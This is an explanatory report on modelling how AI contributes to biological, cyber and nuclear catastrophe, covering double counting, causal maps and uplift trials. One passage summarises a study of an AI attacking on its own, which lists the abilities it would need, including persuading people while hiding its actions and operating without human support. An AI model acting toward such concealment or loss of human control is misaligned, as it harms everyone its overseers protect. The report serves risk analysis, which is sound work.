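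Recording causes in a separate column lets us count events before an investigation is finished. Establishing whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate can take a long time. DARPA's *Bio-Attribution Challenge yields tools to define biothreat origins at speed, scale* (2026) describes a competition by the Pentagon's research agency to build tools for the task. The tournament's questions about laboratory leaks involved the same uncertainty. Williams explains that if a panel of experts gave a 30% chance that an outbreak had come from a laboratory, the outbreak would count as 0.3 of a leak. The AI column can work the same way, so that a pandemic with a 30% chance of having needed AI adds 1 to the biological row and 0.3 to the AI column.

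### Double counting that is harder to spot

The same double counting can enter through the *baseline*, the probability of a catastrophe without AI's help, where it is harder to spot than an "AI: 36" row in a ledger as simple as this one. The 0.15% baseline for lone attackers avoids this problem because the report states what AI adds to it. The higher figure of 1.0% assumes that AI enables an extra ten in every hundred science and engineering graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. AI's contribution is the difference, 0.85 percentage points a year.

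Most estimates of catastrophic risk already include some risk from AI. Suppose a panel of experts puts the chance of a biological catastrophe in the next decade at 20 in 1,000, having allowed for AI progress. An analyst takes this figure as the baseline, adds 10 in 1,000 for AI from a separate study of uplift, and reports 30. This counts AI's contribution twice, and the total should still be 20. To avoid the error, the analyst could ask the panel for two figures, one assuming that AI capabilities stay at their level on a stated date and one assuming that AI develops as the panel expects. If only the second figure exists, the analyst can use it as the total but should not add anything for AI.

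A forecast from 2022 includes whatever effect the forecasters then expected AI to have, which may be much too small. To update the forecast, an analyst has to take out the old effect and put in a new one, which is impossible if nobody recorded how large the old one was.

A scenario can also be counted twice under different names. A team working on pandemics might describe NTI's fictional outbreak as an engineered pandemic, while a team working on AI describes it as malicious use of AI. Double counting is most likely when each hazard has its own team, as in RAND's assessment. Before anyone assigns probabilities, the teams should compare their scenarios by who acts, what tools they use and what causes the harm. The two descriptions of the outbreak would then match, and one team could delete its copy.

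Overlapping groups also cause double counting inside a model of shared causes. At the American site with five diesel generators and seven groups, a fault that disabled both of the first reactor's generators could be counted three times, once in the group of all five generators, once in the group of those two and the site's spare, and once in the group of those two alone. According to the NRC, duplicate groups like these result from trying to avoid underestimating shared failures.

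The NRC's remedy is to put redundant components that use the same failure data in one group and delete the duplicates. Each reactor's model at that site would keep a single group, containing the reactor's own two generators and the spare. Where generators can supply either reactor, the NRC keeps a second group that spans both reactors but scales down that group's parameters. In the NRC's example, this cuts the probability of losing all four generators together from 46 in a million to 4.6 in a million.

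A model of AI risk would count some catastrophes twice if it included one shared cause called "stolen models" and another called "misuse of powerful models", because an attack with a stolen model fits both. The analyst can merge the two causes or define misuse to exclude attacks with stolen models.

### The tournament of 2022

The tournament is a useful case because the problem arose even though its organisers wrote unusually careful definitions. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological risk and related subjects, and 89 were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, and could win money for persuading others. Because forecasts for 2100 could not be checked in time, the organisers rewarded long-range forecasters for predicting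 what other participants would say. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the superforecasters' median probabilities of a catastrophe by 2100:

| Source of catastrophe | Median |
|---|---|
| Biological | 1.8% |
| AI | 2.13% |
| Nuclear | 4% |
| Non-anthropogenic, such as asteroids | 0.05% |
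| Sum of these rows | 7.98% |
| Any source, asked as a separate question | 9.05% |

An AI-made pathogen could belong in two of these rows. The biological questions covered deaths caused by a pathogen. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tournament's rule for AI applied to extinction. AI had to be the direct or proximate cause, but this included events that would have been extremely unlikely "but for" substantial AI involvement in the year before. If an AI system designed a virus six months before the virus was released, the deaths would count under both AI and pathogens. If it designed the virus three years before, they might count only under pathogens.

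Participants seem to have counted such events under AI. In the explanations that teams wrote for their forecasts of AI catastrophe, many forecasters mentioned an AI developing or releasing a "super pathogen", and one team argued that military use of AI was making nuclear war more likely. The organisers worried that discussing pathogens could spread dangerous ideas, so they asked about biological catastrophe only in surveys before and after the tournament, which did not collect written reasons. It is therefore unclear how much of the 1.8% forecast for biological catastrophe involves AI.

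The same event could also go uncounted. The tournament had separate questions on biological attacks by states and by non-state actors, which Williams defines as individuals, groups or organisations with no official link to a government. The experts' estimates of overall biological risk seemed high compared with their estimates for these two kinds of attack. Williams suggests that they may have been thinking of an AI releasing a pathogen on its own, which might fit neither category.

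The rows add up to about one percentage point less than the total, whereas counting AI-made pathogens and AI-triggered wars in two rows each might be expected to make them add up to more. This does not rule out overlap, partly because medians need not add up even when every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three forecasters each put the total risk at 9% and think that only one catastrophe can happen. One gives 7% to pandemics and 1% each to AI and nuclear war, another gives the 7% to AI, and the third gives it to nuclear war. The median for each hazard is 1%, so the medians add up to 3%, while the median total is 9%. If each forecaster instead gives 0% to a different hazard and 5% to each of the other two, the medians add up to 15% and the median total is 10%.

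The real discrepancy is probably smaller, because participants who gave high figures for one risk tended to give high figures for the others. But the biological row is the sum of two medians, 0.8% for engineered pathogens and 1% for natural ones, from a survey that not everybody in the tournament answered. The total also covers catastrophes that have no row, such as a conventional war that kills 10% of humanity. One and a half percentage points of other causes could easily hide half a point of double counting.

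The one-point gap is also not large compared with the uncertainty in the answers. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". The table does support the organisers' decision to ask for the total separately. For the chance of at least one catastrophe, the 9.05% is a better starting point than the sum of the rows.

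Overlap would matter more in the experts' figures. Their median total was 20%, and the AI experts' median for AI catastrophe was 12%. If a quarter of that 12% involved engineered pathogens, the overlap would equal the biological experts' entire 3% estimate for engineered pathogens.

These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. Participants stopped updating them a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI has since advanced much faster than most of them expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* looks at three AI benchmark scores and an AI gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given these four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For the gold medal, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, the figures were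 2.3% and 8.6%.

The institute found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the questions resolved so far and their views on long-term risk, and underestimating AI's progress does not necessarily mean underestimating its danger. But the superforecasters did link the two in a follow-up survey. Their median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 1% assuming artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, and about 0.2% without that assumption. By their own reasoning, expecting faster progress should have raised their 2.13% estimate.

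### "But for AI" and the nearest cause

The tournament's rule for AI combined two tests of causation that often give different results. Under the *but-for* test, AI caused a catastrophe if the catastrophe would not have happened without it. Under the *nearest-cause* test, only the last important cause before the catastrophe is responsible. In NTI's scenario, the nearest cause is the virus, or perhaps the extremists who released it, so AI bears no responsibility. Under the but-for test, AI is fully responsible if the group could not have engineered the virus without it.

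Nearest-cause shares always add up to 100%, because each event has one nearest cause. But-for shares can add up to more. Six of the 16 nuclear wars in the ledger needed AI. Suppose that 12 of the 16 also needed missiles kept ready to launch within minutes, and that 14 needed a political crisis. The shares are then 37.5%, 75% and 87.5%, which add up to 200%. A war that needed all three conditions counts in full towards each share, because removing any one of them would have prevented it.

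Each share measures how many wars removing that condition alone would prevent, so the shares cannot be added to find the effect of removing two. Removing both AI and the launch-ready missiles would prevent between 12 and 16 wars, but adding their shares of six and 12 gives 18, which is more wars than the ledger contains. Ord's risk factors overlap in the same way.

But-for shares can also add up to less than 100%. If a group could have got the same help from an AI system or a corrupt virologist, removing either one would change nothing, so neither is assigned a share. This matters for AI because developers often defend a model by saying that the information is available elsewhere. Where that is true, restricting one model achieves little, but restricting every source could still prevent the attack.

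Nobody can rerun history to see whether a particular disaster would have happened without AI, so in practice the but-for test gives a probability. If AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, and prevents none that would otherwise have happened, 85% of such epidemics would be due to AI, although investigators might not be able to tell which ones.

In a common-cause model, it makes sense to assign each event to a row by its nearest physical cause and to fill in the AI column using the but-for test. Each event then appears in only one row, and the column shows how many events would not have happened without AI. Using the nearest cause for both would make AI's contribution close to zero and any measure that acts on AI look pointless.

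Even a correct column omits the catastrophes that AI prevented. Suppose that AI-designed vaccines stopped four pandemics that would otherwise have passed the threshold. Without AI, there would then be 14 biological catastrophes in 1,000 decades, made up of the ten that did not depend on AI and the four that the vaccines stopped. Removing AI altogether would prevent a net six catastrophes, while a measure that blocked misuse and left vaccine research alone could prevent ten.

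## Tracing the channels from AI to biological, cyber and nuclear risk

The AI column of the ledger records how many catastrophes would not have happened without AI, but not how AI contributed to them. To show how, an analyst draws a causal map, a diagram in which an arrow from one box to another means that changing the first would change the probability of the second. An analyst who leaves out an arrow is claiming that the first box has no direct effect on the second.

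Assessors map the causal links before estimating probabilities because they cannot usefully estimate a probability until they agree on what leads to what. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) trace causal chains in both directions between the features of an AI system and harm to society, and ask assessors to write down the assumptions behind their estimates. Sienicki and Sienicki add that each causal link needs its own argument. For example, a model finding flaws in test software supports the link from AI to finding flaws, but it doesn't show that a grid's operators would fail to restore power.

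The map could become endlessly detailed. Bales gives the deliberately absurd example of treating disinformation spread on Monday and on Tuesday as separate harms. A sensible rule is to split a box only if AI affects its parts differently, or if some measure could act on one part alone.

### The steps AI could change

*Converging Risks* (2026), a report by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), starts from a formula common in national security, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. It argues that AI can raise all three terms at once. The report treats the formula as a rough guide because attackers adapt to defences, so the terms are not independent. A causal map can include that adaptation as an arrow from defences back to the attacks people attempt.

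| What AI could change | Biological | Cyber | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make an attempt | More people without specialist training | More people without specialist training | Hardly anyone new, since nine countries own all the warheads |
| How often they try | More often, if planning becomes easier | Much more often, since software can repeat an attack cheaply | More often, if leaders fear losing their weapons |
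| How often they succeed | More often, with better advice and design | More often, with faster discovery of flaws | More often, with better tracking of enemy forces |
| How fast a crisis moves | Little change once a disease is spreading | Possibly too fast for people to follow | Less time to check an alarm |
| How well defenders respond | Earlier detection and quicker vaccines | Quicker patching | Fewer false alarms, if the AI is reliable |

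AI could raise biological risk by enabling more people to cause harm or by making the most capable people more dangerous. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology to create new pathogens. It also quotes the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink, who expects chatbots mainly to lower the barriers for newcomers and specialised biological design tools mainly to extend what experts can do. These effects need separate arrows in the model because restricting chatbots would not limit the design tools.

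Analysts disagree about how much AI increases biological risk, because laboratory work takes practical skill that people struggle to learn from text. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier. One of its cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The case is evidence against the general claim that outsiders cannot acquire such skills, but it is weaker evidence about biology, where the techniques are different.

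Nuclear risk differs in that AI could raise it without giving anyone a new weapon. Deterrence depends on each side believing that it could strike back after an attack. BlueDot Impact lists several ways AI might undermine that belief, including finding submarines, guiding strikes against mobile launchers and improving missile defence. Sceptics reply that the oceans are vast and the drones searching them have limited sensors and short battery lives.

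Even if the sceptics are right about submarines, leaders might not believe them. In a World Economic Forum article (2018), the RAND researcher Edward Geist warned that AI might make people "think they're going to lose if they hesitate", which would make war more likely even with humans in control. The map therefore needs separate boxes for whether a country's forces are vulnerable and whether its leaders think they are.

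### Channels that lower the risk

AI also protects people, as the last row of the table shows. Bales leaves out the possibility that AI helps cyber defence more than attack, because he wants to examine the scenarios in which AI goes most badly wrong. That is reasonable when describing a threat, but a model of net risk has to include the benefits.

Each arrow therefore needs a sign, positive if AI raises the risk and negative if it lowers it. When AI does both, the analyst should draw two arrows instead of one with a net sign. For example, an AI system that finds software flaws helps attackers until operators install the patch, and helps defenders afterwards. Faster patching would shorten the harmful period without changing the AI system.

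AI can also raise one risk and lower another, in which case this common cause makes the two catastrophes less likely to coincide than if they were independent. Suppose AI is advanced in half of all possible decades. A cyber catastrophe has a 3% chance in those decades and a 1% chance in the others. The figures are reversed for a biological catastrophe, because advanced AI speeds up vaccine development. Each catastrophe has a 2% chance overall, so independence would give a joint probability of 0.04%. The actual joint probability is 3% × 1% in both kinds of decade, or 0.03%.

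### What the three risks share

The channels that make AI a common cause are the ones that reach two or more catastrophes from the same source.

The most obvious candidate for a common cause is a general model with skills in several fields. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes using a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The discovery did not affect any system in use, but it shows that a model not built specifically for codebreaking can do advanced work in the field. FAS argues more broadly that skills developed in one domain may transfer to another, while noting that performance remains uneven. If developers can remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology without harming its programming ability, the map should have separate boxes for the two skills.

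Another candidate is the release or theft of a model's *weights*, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Anyone with a copy can try to remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Wisakanto and colleagues worry that dangerous capabilities could spread quickly because openly available models are not far behind the leading ones. Publishing the weights widens the group that can attempt a biological or cyber attack. But a hostile government that steals them and keeps them secret probably already has expert biologists and hackers, so the theft mainly makes existing attackers more effective.

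Competition may be the channel that most clearly contributes to all three risks. FAS argues that commercial and geopolitical pressure weakens the incentive to slow down or invest in shared safety. A company rushing to release a model may cut short its biological and cyber tests, and a military in a hurry to match a rival may connect AI to its nuclear warning systems too early.

These channels mostly begin with people who misuse AI or deploy it carelessly, but RAND's 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* considered an AI that attacks by itself. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team asked only whether an AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change, not whether it would try. The team concluded that launching all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads would probably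 leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. The team thought a combination of pathogens could kill nearly everyone it reached, but that isolated communities would remain a serious obstacle to extinction.

Whichever route it took, the AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating without human support. On a causal map, the routes would share these four boxes, and blocking any one of them would close every route that RAND studied.

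But the list applies only to extinction. A nuclear war that left most people alive would still be a catastrophe by the thresholds used for the ledger, and an AI could start one even if it couldn't survive alone afterwards. If a human attacker used AI, the attacker would supply the aim, so the AI would not need its own. The Existential Risk Observatory also objects that an AI already in control would not be limited to RAND's routes and could take as long as it liked. If so, losing control of AI needs its own box, with arrows to outcomes that don't involve warheads or pathogens.

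### Assessing a discovery about a shared component

The three risks may also depend on the same infrastructure, such as electricity, satellites and cryptography. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, quotes the US National Security Agency (NSA) as saying that national security systems, critical infrastructure and nearly all other modern technology depend on cryptography. An AI system that broke a common cipher could therefore expose hospitals, power grids and military networks at once. The link to pandemics is weaker, because releasing a pathogen doesn't require breaking a cipher.

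In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published results on *lattice cryptography*, which relies on hard mathematical problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Governments are adopting it because large quantum computers could break older methods. The main result was a faster quantum attack on problems involving *module lattices*, the structured lattices on which the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA are based. On a causal map, this would go in a box labelled "AI weakens a shared component", and the analyst would then have to decide how strong the arrows leading out of it are.

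The first thing to check is whether the attack works against the systems people use. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, breaking the standards this way would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. The running time grows roughly as

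n^(p(k) × log n),

where n is the size of each structured component, k is the number of components and p(k) is a polynomial in k. As n increases, this grows much more slowly than an exponential, which is why the result matters to mathematicians. But the standards keep n at 256 and gain security by increasing k. With logarithms to base 2, 256^(log 256) is 2^64, so if p(k) were only 16, the attack would already need 2^1024 operations. CIRG estimates that the true cost is far above 2^1000 even for the smallest versions of the standards, and the attacker would also need a large quantum computer.

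The analyst must also consider how the attack might change. CIRG expects researchers to improve it soon, but does not know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. Finally, the damage from a successful attack would depend on how quickly operators could replace the component. CIRG recommends building systems that can switch schemes quickly, and combining schemes that rest on different mathematics.

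On 3 December, NIST (2026), the US agency that issues the standards, announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in the standards. An analyst should therefore keep the arrow on the map but assign this discovery no current effect on the probability of catastrophe, and revisit that estimate if anyone finds an attack that needs less computation than the earlier ones. Other results from the same research had a small protective effect because they strengthened the case for cryptography based on unstructured lattices.

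NIST's reassurance doesn't cover a separate discovery announced that week. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that AI companies had told the US government about findings that affect some cryptography now in use, although officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a day later that the discovery was valid and separate from Anthropic's published work. Because the centre would not name the algorithms, an outside analyst doesn't know which systems depend on them and can only give this discovery its own arrow, with a wide range of possible strengths.

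The NSA responded by urging a faster move to the new standards. This surprised Schneier, a security expert, who pointed out that the new algorithms are all relatively young. If everyone adopts the same ones, a flaw discovered later will affect everyone. That is a reason to follow CIRG's advice and standardise more varied designs, even if they are less efficient.

### How a cyberattack could start a nuclear war

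A weakness in cryptography could also start a cascade, if hackers used it to enter a warning system and fake an attack. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov's warning system reported five incoming missiles, and he correctly judged that the alarm was false. A malfunction caused that alarm, but hackers might be able to produce a similar one, and another officer might believe it.

Interference with command systems could also stop a country from responding to a real attack. BlueDot Impact lists cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate as one way AI could undermine deterrence. Even if intruders disabled nothing, a government that found them in its command network could struggle to tell whether they were spying or preparing for a first strike, and might decide that waiting was too dangerous.

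Neither kind of interference has to do much damage by itself, so it usually wouldn't count as a cyber catastrophe under the ledger's rules. The arrow to nuclear war should therefore start from a box for "intrusion into nuclear systems". Starting it from "cyber catastrophe" would make the model wrongly predict that preventing long blackouts would prevent these wars. It would also exaggerate how often cyber and nuclear catastrophes happen together, since most of these wars would add only one event to the ledger.

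AI can strengthen this cascade by making intrusions easier and by leaving leaders less time to check what they see. If AI doubled both the chance of a dangerous intrusion and the chance that leaders reacted to it by launching, the risk from this route would quadruple. An ordinary causal diagram has no symbol for effects that multiply, so the analyst should note the multiplication beside the arrows. FAS credits Cold War hotlines and early-warning protocols with making misunderstandings less dangerous. Similar measures would make an intrusion less likely to lead to a launch, whether or not AI had helped the hackers.

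### Is AI the cause or a symptom?

Rivalry between great powers pushes them to develop AI quickly, and it created nuclear danger decades before modern AI existed. Hazardous AI and nuclear war could therefore tend to occur in the same decades even if AI had no effect on nuclear risk. Statisticians call a factor like rivalry, which influences both a suspected cause and its suspected effect, a *confounder*.

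A causal diagram shows the two readings as different arrangements of arrows:

- AI as a symptom: AI ← rivalry → nuclear war
- AI as a cause: rivalry → AI → nuclear war

Suppose rivalry is intense in half of all decades. AI becomes hazardous in 80% of the intense decades and 20% of the calm ones. If AI is only a symptom of rivalry, nuclear war has a 3% chance in an intense decade and a 1% chance in a calm one, whatever happens with AI. If AI is the cause, nuclear war has a 2.6% chance when AI is hazardous and a 1.4% chance when it is contained, whatever the level of rivalry.

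| Chance of nuclear war in a decade | AI as a symptom | AI as a cause |
|---|---|---|
| When AI happens to be hazardous | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| When AI happens to be contained | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Overall | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| If governments contained AI in every decade | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| If rivalry were calm in every decade | 1.0% | 1.64% |

The top three rows are identical for both readings, so observing that war is more common when AI is hazardous can't tell us which is right. The readings differ only among decades with the same level of rivalry, where the risk of war still varies with the state of AI (2.6% versus 1.4%) if AI is a cause, but not if it is a symptom.

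Analysts have no decades-long record to draw on, so they have to ask experts a conditional question: if rivalry stayed at its present level, how much would containing AI reduce the risk of nuclear war? A convincing answer would have to identify how AI raises that risk, such as by shortening warning times.

Both readings are probably partly true. Nuclear danger existed before modern AI, so rivalry must have a direct arrow to nuclear war, but AI plausibly has its own arrow through warning and deterrence. AI may also make rivalry worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that advanced AI could make the future seem more "all-or-nothing" and so raise the stakes of great-power conflict.

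Standard causal diagrams do not allow loops, so the analyst has to give each variable a date. Rivalry in 2026 could affect AI in 2030, which could affect rivalry in 2032 and then the chance of war. When estimating AI's effect on war, the analyst should hold 2026 rivalry constant because it is a confounder, but not 2032 rivalry, because that would remove the part of the effect that passes through rivalry.

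Rivalry also affects the other two risks because it encourages governments to build biological weapons and attack each other's networks. A model that omits rivalry would attribute all the resulting correlation to AI and overstate how much upstream measures could achieve.

### Choosing the AI state

The AI state needs a more precise definition than "how advanced AI is", because a highly capable model on a secure server creates different dangers from a weaker one that anyone can download. Analysts could define it by capability, access or governance, depending on what they want to know.

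Capability, meaning what the best systems can do, is useful for forecasting how the risks will change as AI improves. Access, meaning who can use those systems without working safeguards, is useful for studying misuse by small groups and for showing the benefit of protecting model weights from theft. Governance is usually more useful for nuclear risk, because the governments involved will have powerful AI anyway, and the danger depends largely on where they install it and how much time they leave for human judgement.

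Sienicki and Sienicki combine these ideas in a "capability-control gap", the difference between what AI can do and society's capacity to control it. They acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed scale. A single figure for the gap would also not show whether an intervention had slowed AI down or improved control.

An analyst can test a proposed definition of the AI state by imagining that one catastrophe has happened and checking whether the probability of another should change. Suppose the definition covers only capability, and a small group causes a cyber catastrophe with a stolen model. The probability of a biological attack should rise, because other groups may have the same model. The two risks are therefore not independent given the AI state, so the definition should also include who has access to the models.

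A more detailed model requires experts to estimate more probabilities. With two levels each for capability, access and governance, there are eight AI states, so three catastrophes need 24 probabilities. A simpler version might have three states: limited capabilities, dangerous capabilities under effective control, and dangerous capabilities that small groups can use freely. That needs nine probabilities, or 18 with two levels of rivalry, which is still a lot to ask of experts who have almost no data.

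However many states there are, their definitions must not mention the catastrophes. If "hazardous" means "likely to cause a pandemic", hazardous AI will cause pandemics in the model whatever the evidence. A better definition would be that, before a stated date, a small group can run an AI model that has no safeguards and passes a named test of dangerous skills. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could still agree on whether that had happened.

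## Estimating how much AI changes each risk

No historical record gives the probability of each catastrophe in each AI state. Analysts can start from a *risk ratio*, which is the probability of a catastrophe with AI at some level of ability divided by its probability without AI. If the chance of nuclear war in a decade is 2% without AI and 3% with it, the ratio is 1.5.

The ratio is meaningful only if both probabilities describe the same event over the same period, with only AI differing between them. Few published estimates meet that standard. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and concluded that the field has no consensus on the state of the art. The evidence for biological risk comes from randomised trials and expert forecasts, for cyber risk from models and records of ordinary losses, and for nuclear risk mostly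 from simulations.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the most direct estimates for biological risk. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters to estimate the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. It then asked how their estimates would change if large language models (LLMs) passed various tests by early 2026.

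The median expert gave a 0.3% chance, rising to 1.5% if an LLM matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The generalists gave similar answers.

That looks like a risk ratio of five, but the 0.3% does not describe a world without AI. It is an average over futures in which LLMs pass the test and futures in which they don't. Suppose an expert thought LLMs had a 10% chance of passing by early 2026. Writing x for the risk if they failed,

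0.3% = 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × x,

so x is about 0.17% and the ratio is nine. Even this compares strong AI with weaker AI.

There is also reason to think that 1.5% is too high. Most participants did not expect LLMs to match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. If the experts' conditional forecasts were right, the risk for 2028 should now be about 1.5%. Yet when the institute surveyed a panel of 77 forecasters some months after o3 passed the test, their median forecast was still 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Perhaps the first panel expected an LLM that could pass the test to be more useful to an attacker than o3 turned out to be.

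Forecasts seem to vary less between panels when they are conditional on what people can do with AI. The first panel's median expert gave 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. The second panel gave 1.3% if half of the novices in a laboratory trial completed a set of related tasks. Both panels worked with the same institute, and the conditions are not identical. Still, the agreement is a reason to define the AI state by what people have done with AI's help and to give test scores less weight.

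The experts also thought that safeguards could remove about nine-tenths of the increase from 0.3% to 1.25%. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented *jailbreaking* (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. This estimate also assumed that leading models were proprietary, so it does not apply to an AI state in which anyone can download an equally capable model and strip out its safeguards.

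### The Active Site trial

AI models beat experts on written biology tests well before anyone knew whether they helped people in a laboratory. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site ran a randomised trial to test whether beginners could use such knowledge to get results in a laboratory.

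*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the trial. It involved 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, with safety training but no instructions for the experiments. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The core tasks were to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus of a kind used in gene therapy.

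Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79, but with only nine successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

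Hong and colleagues combined results across tasks after the trial ended. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a fivefold benefit from these models is very unlikely.

This result may be less reassuring if an attacker has more than eight weeks. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and it finished the cell task about six days sooner. Somebody with a year might turn that head start into a finished virus. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and more time does not help a person who can't recognise the errors. People who used the models more did no better at the cell task. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

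The models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025, and the trial included no trained biologists, who could spot mistakes and ask better questions. The trial therefore measures AI's effect on only one group of possible attackers at one point in time.

### Why a fivefold laboratory effect means a twofold rise in risk

Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed the second panel before and after its members learned the trial's results, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The panel had 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median prediction was that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%.

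Three months later, 65 of them answered again. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This change was small given that they had expected AI to more than double the success rate, which suggests that most of them did not think novices' lack of laboratory skill was the main thing keeping the risk low.

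Their answers to a hypothetical question support the same conclusion. If a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median forecast for an outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. The forecast risk would only slightly more than double, even though AI made success in the laboratory five times as likely.

If AI helps with only one step of a biological attack, the need to complete other steps, such as choosing a pathogen, avoiding detection and releasing it, keeps the overall risk small but does not weaken AI's proportional effect on it. If an attack needs three steps with chances of 10%, 10% and 5%, and AI raises the last to 25%, the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises fivefold, from 0.05% to 0.25%.

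Other routes to an outbreak do change it. Parry and colleagues counted accidental releases as well as attacks, and a laboratory leak does not depend on what novices can do. Neither does an attack by a state with its own virologists. If a share f of the risk rises in proportion to novices' success and the rest stays the same, a fivefold effect multiplies the total by

(1 − f) + 5f = 1 + 4f.

Setting this equal to 0.7 / 0.3 gives an f of about a third. For a trial in which 50% succeeded, the panel's answer was 1.3%. The success rate would then be ten times higher, so 1 + 9f = 1.3 / 0.3, which gives a similar f of about 0.37. The forecasters answered as though roughly a third of the risk came from people with a novice's skills.

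This calculation assumes that real attackers resemble the novices. A determined group that already had an 80% chance of making a virus could not become five times more likely to succeed, so its chance would rise by a smaller factor. The calculation also starts from median estimates, and the panel disagreed widely. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, although the range narrowed once the panel had seen the trial's results and each other's forecasts.

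For a common-cause model, f is more useful than the fivefold or twofold figure alone, because an analyst can apply a new laboratory result only to the part of the risk it concerns.

### Newer biological studies

Nobody appears to have published a similarly large laboratory trial with the models of late 2026. The forecasters expected the success rate with AI to reach only 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. But people have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve, so a new trial would be more informative than these forecasts.

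Studies done at a computer have found larger effects than laboratory work has. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which 57 biology novices answered written questions or completed coding tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares such studies and lists the result as a 4.16-fold improvement in accuracy. It also lists ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 from another controlled trial, and several earlier studies that found no significant effect. Using 4.16 as the ratio for an epidemic would assume that accuracy on written and coding tasks carries over fully to the laboratory, and the Active Site results undermine that assumption.

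Small studies cannot establish how much AI changes a risk. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees inserted a gene into bacteria, five of them with the help of OpenAI's o1. With only five people in each group, one person performing unusually badly could reverse the result.

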